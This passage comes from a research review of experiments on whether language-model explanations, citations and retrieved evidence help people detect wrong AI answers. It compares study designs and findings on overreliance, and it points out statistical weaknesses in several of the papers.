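González and colleagues hypothesize that explanations may help when they give people information they did not already have, which might reconcile these results. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and highlighting a review only marks words the reader can already see, but a Wikipedia passage may supply a fact the reader needs.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way through. Without help, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can quickly follow it and see whether it hits a wall.

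Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five that did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed that explanations produced such an improvement. But Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, when the results were already public, and at least one entry is debatable. They count the trivia experiment as a success, although Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both of them, had pointed out that it never reported the computer's own accuracy on those questions.

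The simpler hypothesis fits the earlier experiments fairly well. It would explain why evidence helped in the voice-assistant study and arguments did not help with the LSAT. It also fits the small effect of QED, because everyone in that study already had the passage. But it doesn't easily explain why the trivia experts benefited most from highlights on a question they were already reading. The highlights may have saved them time, or shown them whether the computer had used the right clues.

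New information alone is also not enough. The spoken paragraph contained everything in the spoken sentence and more, yet it was less useful. The sentence about Saint Anthony was probably new to most people, but it was the wrong information.

A more direct test is to withhold a necessary fact from some people and supply it to others. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) did this in *What Else Do I Need to Know?* with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles. For instance, a system is asked to name the non-Swedish actress who starred in *The Light Between Oceans* and answers "Alicia Vikander". The answer is wrong because Vikander is Swedish, which is stated in a passage about her but not in the passage about the film.

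The researchers analysed the judgements of 95 people, who each saw seven right answers and three wrong ones. People accepted 61% of the wrong answers when they saw only the first passage, and 47% when they saw both. They accepted nearly the same share of right answers either way (89% and 88%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious of every answer. Highlighting the important sentences in both passages made almost no further difference, as people still accepted 46% of the wrong answers.

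This is good evidence that missing information matters, though the fall was only borderline significant by the researchers' own statistical threshold. The second passage had to be relevant. People in a group that sometimes got an unhelpful one accepted 93% of the right answers when the passage was useful, but only 74% when it wasn't. Even people who had every fact they needed accepted almost half of the wrong answers. They also seemed more confident in their mistaken judgements, which suggests that a fuller explanation can reassure people who have not worked through it.

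Showing people evidence can help them judge a claim even when the system gives no answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge claims that others had written to be hard to check. Accuracy was 59% with no help and 73% with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, which took people about two and a half minutes per claim. Another group saw only an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs. They were about as accurate overall as the people who read the paragraphs, but on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong they scored 35%, compared with 54% for the paragraph readers. Each group had only 16 people, but the gap suggests that it matters whether people see the evidence itself or an account of it.

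The hypothesis that showing the passage helps should therefore be limited to cases where the passage contains the fact that would expose a mistake and people can find that fact and connect it with the question.

### Citations in AI search

AI search often puts the evidence behind a link. If the hypothesis is right, an unopened link should not help readers spot a wrong answer, because it gives them no new information. It could still make the answer look better supported.

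Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each reply. The replies came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to web pages that a search had found for the reply, while others saw pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted replies with random citations more than replies with none, but less than replies with relevant citations. They trusted replies with five citations no more than replies with one.

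People checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any, or just under 10%. Even moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. People gave lower trust ratings to the replies they checked, but this does not show that checking reduced trust, because they may have checked the replies they already doubted.

In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding references increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and the increase was the same whether the links were valid or invalid (broken or made up).

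More recent products seem to have the same problem. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users of several chat assistants hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were still mostly satisfied, and often agreed with an answer without looking at its references.

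These findings fit the hypothesis but do not fully test it. The two trust experiments measured how credible people found the replies, not whether they could tell right ones from wrong ones. Many of Li and Aral's questions were about policy disputes, such as whether gun control reduces crime, where it is hard to say which answer is right.

The results also don't show whether people would do better if the evidence were easier to reach. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people often ignored clickable links but paid more attention to sources when the answer included the evidence, for example in a drop-down panel. Evidence presented this way is closer to the on-screen sentence in the voice-assistant study, which people could read in a few seconds without leaving the page.

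## Do the explanations that language models write help people judge their answers?

An explanation written by a language model usually supports the model's answer, right or wrong, whereas a retrieved passage can contradict the answer because whoever wrote the passage wasn't trying to support it. A reader might notice a weak step in the model's explanation, or might find it convincing. Several experiments published since 2025 have tested which happens, with mixed results.

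### An explanation, some links, or both

Kim and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering, they saw a response from "Theta", a fictional system that the researchers told them was a prototype similar to ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the explanations in advance, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine also running GPT-4o.

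Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants weren't told this. Both right and wrong answers came in four versions: alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

| Added to the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
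| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column follows from the other two, because half of the answers were wrong.)

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Many participants would probably have given the same wrong answer without Theta, so the full 78.2% should not be attributed to Theta's influence.

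Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation raised people's agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by almost five. The explanations mostly made people agree more. There is little evidence that they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because Kim and colleagues did not report a significant difference between the two increases.

Explanations also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, an explanation raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%.

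A follow-up question might not have helped them much anyway. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for a step-by-step explanation or telling it that it was wrong. They reached the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

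Nine of the 16 also took at least some of ChatGPT's explanations as accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected that idea.

### Why did links help when few people opened them?

Links without an explanation were more useful. They raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Yet people opened a link on only about a quarter of the questions that had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 opened one every time.

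When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had no links. Opening the links probably helped, since 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it. But people chose when to click, and those who clicked may have been more careful or already suspicious. It is less clear why unopened links would help. The gap between 24.2% and 19.5% may be chance, or people may have learned something from the visible web addresses.

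Even people who opened a link accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so these people had a better chance of spotting the errors than many users of chat assistants do. Kim and colleagues did not test broken or invented links, which Li and Aral found increase trust as much as valid ones.

People also behave differently when someone is watching. In the 16-person study, where a researcher was on a video call, participants checked sources 64% of the time. One participant was calculating how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until a source revealed the mistake. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven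 of those cases.

When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with its answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the links' benefit. Kim and colleagues suggest that a good explanation may make people less inclined to look at the sources. Clicks on the links fell slightly, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.086).

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares evidence and explanation more directly. Participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from documents. They had either the full document, a tool that retrieved the most relevant passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, people did about as well as with the full document and worked faster. They were also quick with the explanation, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse.

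Access to the evidence may protect people from bad explanations. A fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, included in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, found no more overreliance with explanations than without them. Participants used the evidence to spot misleading explanations.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

To get explanations of wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o why the wrong answer was correct. Three of the 12 explanations it wrote were self-contradictory. In one, it wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

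People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Nineteen participants wrote that contradictions had led them to disagree with Theta. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for the reader.

That seems worth trying, but the evidence for it is only three explanations. The researchers had not planned which questions would produce contradictions, and those three may have been easier. The 69.7% figure may be more striking, because it means that people accepted an answer about seven times out of ten even though the paragraph below it contained the figures or facts that refuted it.

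### Arguments about exam problems

Palod and colleagues tested which kind of explanation most misleads people who cannot check the answer. They gave mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges to people who had finished high school. Such people know enough to follow an explanation but would usually struggle to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

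The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** no explanation.
- **Reasoning trace:** everything that DeepSeek R1 wrote before its answer. For one integral this ran to more than a page and included several passages of second thoughts.
- **Summary:** a condensed version of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided argument:** a case for the answer, which another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards.
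- **Two-sided argument:** reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, also by DeepSeek V3.

A trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the question here is only what it does to the reader.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
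| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last column uses the figures in the paper's appendix, which match the acceptance rates. The main text gives 60.4% for both the trace and the two-sided argument.)

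Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, and that only the two-sided argument improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The first claim contradicts their own figures, which show that every kind of explanation lowered false trust compared with seeing only the answer. In a footnote, they attribute the high false trust among people who saw only the answer to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but this doesn't make the claim consistent with the figures.

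The second claim is also too strong. People who saw only the answer accepted right answers about six percentage points more often than wrong ones. This gap was 15 points with the summary, 16 with the one-sided argument, and 21 with either the trace or the two-sided argument. The trace made people accept more right answers without changing how many wrong ones they accepted. The two-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers by less, but it also helped people reject wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation.

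The statistical evidence is much weaker than the averages suggest. Palod and colleagues compared each condition with the two-sided argument, but did not compare the other explanations with the answer alone. Two of the 12 tests of people's judgements were significant. Compared with people who saw the two-sided argument, those who saw only the answer judged less accurately (p = 0.032), and those who saw the one-sided argument had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). Two such results out of 12 tests are not very strong evidence. A simpler comparison puts the two-sided argument's advantage in accuracy over the answer alone between −2.6 and +17.0 points.

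The two-sided arguments also sometimes had little substance. For an integral that DeepSeek R1 had solved correctly, the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether the model made that mistake. Such warnings may make people more careful in general, but they are not evidence that the answer is wrong.

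### Who found which explanation helpful?

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided argument, 72% for the two-sided argument, 64% for the summary and 57% for the trace. The trace scored lowest, although it was the only one of the four texts that DeepSeek R1 had written while working on the problem. The one-sided argument, which scored highest, was written afterwards by a different model.

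When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. A confusing trace may be a useful warning sign, since people who found a trace unhelpful tended to reject the answer and were usually right. However, people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

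The results also depended on how well people thought they knew the problem.

| Condition | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with more time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided argument | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided argument | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

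(The figures are the share of judgements that were correct.)

People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation and worst with the two-sided argument, perhaps because some of them abandoned a correct view after reading it. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with the two-sided argument. Those who could not solve it did slightly better with the trace, which also had the lowest false trust. The two-sided argument therefore helped most only in the middle group, although Palod and colleagues write that such arguments help most when people aren't confident of solving the problem. Some of these results must rest on few judgements (eight correct out of 13 would give 61.5%), so none of the rankings is secure.

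### A case where explanations clearly helped

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law-school admission questions, arguments made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used the same kind of logic question with a newer model, ChatGPT-5, and got a very different result. They divided 80 people into four groups of 20. Everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions and saw the AI's answers, six of which were right.

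| Added to the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

"Corrected" means the person rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one. ChatGPT-5's explanations improved the results in both columns by a wide margin and did better than the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. People with ChatGPT-5's explanations were the only group to outperform the AI alone.

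This result is evidence against the idea that explanations help only when they bring new facts. Perhaps readers can check an argument about a self-contained logic question line by line and notice a bad step. But each group was small, and people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and corrections, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

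The benefit did not extend to another task. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a pattern. Accuracy was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they then saw an explanation, which was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from another model. Confidence, however, rose only when the explanation appeared. In a second experiment with similar puzzles, people who read Claude's explanations corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not significant. This may be partly because a verbal account of a picture is harder to check than a verbal argument about a text.

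### Expert players with two AI teammates

Most of these participants were new to their task. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead studied 23 experienced trivia players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. The players formed nine teams and competed in two tournaments. Before playing, each team picked two AI teammates from 16 agents that other people had built for the event. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp and RodeRunner.

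On the questions where the team and the AIs worked together, play went as follows:

1. The human players agreed on an answer without help.
2. They saw an answer from each of their two AI teammates, with a confidence score and a short explanation.
3. They gave a final answer, the only one that scored.

On one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and they said nitrogen. RodeRunner reasoned correctly but miscounted, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Magicarp answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept nitrogen, which was right.

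The collaboration worked very well. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI teammate chosen at random was right 59.4% of the time, but the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Teams gave up a correct first answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. When they had started out wrong and an AI offered the right answer, they failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. Gor and colleagues call these over-reliance and under-reliance. (Their counts do not quite fit together. The two rates cover 1,664 decisions, but the paper reports 1,440 in total.)

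The 1.7% isn't comparable to the 82.8% in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because it leaves out every case in which the team had no correct answer to give up. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was wrong in about 27% of these cases, so by a rough calculation teams adopted a wrong AI answer in this way in about one decision in eight. Relying on the AI in these cases was sensible in the quiz, where a guess is better than no answer, but it would be less sensible for someone who went away believing the answer.

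### When an AI agrees with a mistake

Under-reliance was concentrated in a small set of 31 cases where the team's first answer was wrong, one AI agreed with it and the other AI had the right answer. Teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%), compared with only 2.0% of cases where neither AI supported the mistake. Confident teams kept the wrong answer more often than unsure ones, in 17 of 21 cases compared with 3 of 10.

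Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may partly explain it, but a reasonable person could have done the same. The team and one AI had independently reached the same answer, and only one AI disagreed. An AI also agreed with the team's first answer in 604 cases where that answer was right, so it usually made sense to take such agreement as a good sign, even though it was misleading in the 31 cases.

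Disagreement from the AIs could also lead teams to abandon a correct answer, which happened in eight of the 62 cases (12.9%) where neither AI supported the team's correct first answer. The paper's text attributes this to cases in which both AIs gave the same wrong answer, but its results table shows no team abandoning a correct answer when the AIs agreed.

### What makes an explanation convincing?

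Every team saw the AIs' explanations, so the tournament can't show whether people would have done worse without them. Players seldom said they were using the explanations. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted why teams had changed their answers when there was a real choice to make. In 55% of 682 such cases, the two AIs had agreed and the team adopted their shared answer. In about 34%, the players relied on their own knowledge. They relied on an explanation in only 30 cases, but were right in 25 of those. When they relied on the confidence scores, they did little better than chance, because different AIs' scores weren't comparable.

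Gor and colleagues then measured 57 features of the explanations, from length to quality of reasoning, and checked how well each one alone predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether people chose it over the other AI's answer.

| Feature of the explanation | What it predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shows understanding of the question | The answer is right | 76% |
| Reasons coherently from clues to answer | The answer is right | 72% |
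| Contains quotation marks | People choose it | 70% |
| Is similar in meaning to the question | People choose it | 66% |
| Shares words with the question | People choose it | 63% |

The features in the lower half of the table did not reliably indicate whether the answer was right. Only grounding in evidence, meaning that the explanation cited specific clues from the question, was near the top of both lists. In one case, an AI with 95% confidence agreed with the players, and another with 80% confidence disagreed. A player said they trusted the second AI's citation more because it used the question's wording. The team switched to the second AI's answer, which was right.

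This fits the voice-assistant study, where evidence that merely shared wording with the question often misled people. But the contrast in the table is probably less clear than it looks. GPT-4o rated how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question, and it may often have been able to answer the question without the explanation. If so, its ratings partly measured whether the answer was right, and a person who didn't know the answer could not have used the same signal. The analysis also shows only what correlated with people's choices, so players may have preferred answers with quotations for a reason other than the quotations.

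### Explanations that admit a weakness

Apart from the two-sided arguments, all the explanations so far supported the answers they came with. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested explanations that disclosed an answer's faults. They showed crowd workers two responses to the same query and asked which they trusted more. One response drew on relevant passages that covered the topic well. The other covered only one aspect of the topic, or came from a language model that used no documents. The workers then saw the same two responses with explanations and chose again.

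The explanation for the better response might include a list of supporting passages, a link from each statement to a source or a note that the response covered several aspects of the topic. The explanation for the weaker one might include a warning that the response could not be traced to any document or a list of important points it left out. Workers preferred the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 of 300 with them.

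That is a large change, but the explanations were close to instructions on which response to choose. The weaker response could also be true, so the experiment measured trust rather than error detection. Six of the 21 participants supplied 60% of the judgements.

The workers' comments are more informative about ordinary use. Some preferred the weaker response because it was clearer or gave practical suggestions. Sources often determined which response workers preferred on factual questions, but workers dismissed them on questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. Even with the explanations, workers did not prefer the better response in 135 of 300 comparisons.

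### Which results apply to newer models?

Stronger models have come out since these studies were done. Kim and colleagues used the mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. The trivia agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and others of that period. The newest model in any of the experiments, ChatGPT-5, is no longer current.

The design that helps people answer most accurately depends on how often the system is right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where half the answers were wrong, people did best with links alone. If people responded to right and wrong answers as they did there, they would do better with links and an explanation than with links alone once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90%, they would answer about 74% of the questions correctly with links and an explanation, and 69% with links alone. Someone who accepted every answer would get 90%.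 So as models improve, a designer who looks only at average accuracy will tend to choose whatever makes people agree with the system, and people will accept its remaining mistakes.

If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer of the obvious signs that helped people notice wrong answers. But if newer models explain their reasoning more clearly, as ChatGPT-5 seems to have done on the logic questions, a careful reader may find a bad step more easily. These studies can't show which effect is larger.

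The findings about people's habits are more likely to last, because they don't depend much on which model wrote the text. People seldom open links, become more confident after reading an explanation, and take agreement between two advisers as a sign that both are right. But habits can change with practice. When the trivia teams' two AIs disagreed, the players picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% by the end, though the rounds had different themes, which may account for some of the improvement. The players also had a scoreboard, whereas someone who asks a chat assistant about an unfamiliar subject may never find out that the answer was wrong.

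## Why do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

Kim and colleagues found that a language model's explanation made people more likely to accept its answer, even when the answer was wrong. Research on human judgement offers several possible reasons, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Account | Why people accept a wrong answer | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow processing | They take a long or fluent explanation as a sign of competence | Making people stop and think |
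| Cost and benefit | Checking seems to take more effort than it is worth | Explanations that are easier to check, or higher stakes |
| Prior belief | The answer fits what they already think | Reasons to consider another answer |
| Limited working memory | They can't hold the explanation in mind while they check it | Short, written explanations |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | They think they understand the explanation better than they do | Asking them to explain it themselves |

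### Length as a sign of competence

The shallow-processing account comes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking that relies on rules of thumb from slow, effortful reasoning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that people form a general impression of an AI's competence and rarely analyse each explanation it gives. People could then be more likely to accept an answer simply because it comes with an explanation.

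In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether length has this effect. They showed 179 people 40 answers each from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

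People rated answers with long explanations as more likely to be correct than answers with short ones, and rated answers with no reasons lowest. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people gave the right one the higher probability 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, compared with 50% for guessing. The analysis favoured no real difference between the long explanations and no reasons.

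Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly. That is plausible, but the long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, so a careful reader who didn't know the subject could also have found them more convincing. Testing explanations padded with empty words would distinguish between the two possibilities.

### Is the answer worth checking?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

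In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the highlighted route made no reliable difference to how often they accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes too, but did not find one.

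They then replaced the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which are much harder to follow. People accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. This counts against the simplest version of shallow processing, in which any explanation makes an answer more acceptable. However, a list of directions lacks the expert tone that a language model's prose often has.

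In one of the other studies, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the mistake more obvious. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in this version, though only 15 people saw it. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last, people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to see the AI's route. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

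This is good evidence that effort and stakes matter, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. Every wrong answer came with a visible error, and people only had to recognise a wall to spot it. A language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain no error that a beginner could find, however long they looked.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also use their account to reinterpret earlier experiments. They suggest that the arguments Bansal and colleagues added to law-school admission questions failed to help because they were too hard to check. ChatGPT-5's explanations did help with similar questions, which would fit the account if those explanations were easier to check. But without a separate measure of effort, it is too easy to make the account fit any result by inferring the effort a task takes from whether the explanation helped.

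### Wrong answers that feel right

People tend to accept an answer that fits what they already believe, and to look less hard for reasons against it. Gor and colleagues' trivia teams, for example, usually kept a wrong answer when one of their AI teammates agreed with it. People can also start their own thinking from the system's answer, which psychologists call anchoring. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions if they chose before seeing the AI's choice. But people who answer first may then defend that answer.

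Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In their first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short rationale.

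| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

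The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Still, accuracy fell by 14 points when the chatbot was wrong, so it must have misled some people who would otherwise have been right. The experiment can't show whether people would also have accepted a wrong answer that didn't feel right. It also can't show how much the rationales mattered, because nobody saw the chatbot's answers without them.

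The cost-benefit account does not easily explain these results, because such answers take little effort to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. A defender of the account could reply that people saw no reason to spend even a few seconds checking. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. This changed how well people did overall, but wrong advice still made them less accurate.

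### Too much to hold in mind

To check an explanation, a person has to hold the question and the earlier steps in working memory, which is limited, while taking in the next step. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests that people may accept an answer without verifying it when a task demands more than they can process. If so, dense explanations should make people more likely to accept wrong answers, and spoken ones even more so, because a listener can't reread the earlier steps.

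The voice-assistant study by González and colleagues fits this account, since people judged answers less accurately when they heard a paragraph than when they read it. But going back over speech also takes effort, so the cost-benefit account predicts the same result. Written directions through a maze also take effort to follow and are hard to keep in mind.

Offering people money might distinguish between the two accounts, because it can persuade them to try harder but can't give them a larger working memory. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered their 50-cent bonus only to people who saw the highlighted route or no explanation. If the bonus had made no difference to people who saw the written directions, that would have favoured the working-memory account.

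Shaw and Nave tested a related limit by giving some people only 30 seconds per question. Without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the limit didn't rely on the chatbot more, although they should have if people turn to AI when they can't think a problem through. They consulted it on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% without the limit, and followed its wrong advice about as often (72.3% and 74.6%). This is only indirect evidence about working memory. Consulting a chatbot also takes time, and people running out of time may have lowered the measured rate of following its advice.

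### Mistaking a familiar argument for an understood one

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

A system's explanation could create a similar illusion. A reader may understand every sentence of an explanation for the answer "Jones" and feel able to judge the argument, without noticing that the explanation never establishes which work the question is about.

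Plenty of evidence shows that AI advice makes people too sure of themselves. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% among people with the chatbot and 65.3% among those without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

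But confidence in an answer is different from believing that one understands it. Someone may be confident because they trust the chatbot, while knowing that they couldn't defend its reasoning. Researchers could use Rozenblit and Keil's method to distinguish the two, by asking people to explain the system's argument in their own words and then seeing whether they still accepted the answer. Shaw and Nave measured confidence but did not ask participants for such explanations.

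### Making people think first

If people accept wrong answers because they don't stop to think, a system could make them stop. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with cognitive forcing functions, design features that interrupt quick judgements. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

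Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- **Answer first:** they made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove.

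| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance considerably, but people still did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI. It also didn't significantly improve performance across all questions. A rough calculation from the table suggests this is because forcing also lowered performance when the AI was right. In those cases, people with forcing chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the explanation immediately. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting or clicking.

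People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Buçinca and colleagues also report, based on correlations across the designs, that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. But on average, people did not rate forcing significantly lower than simple explanations on trust or preference.

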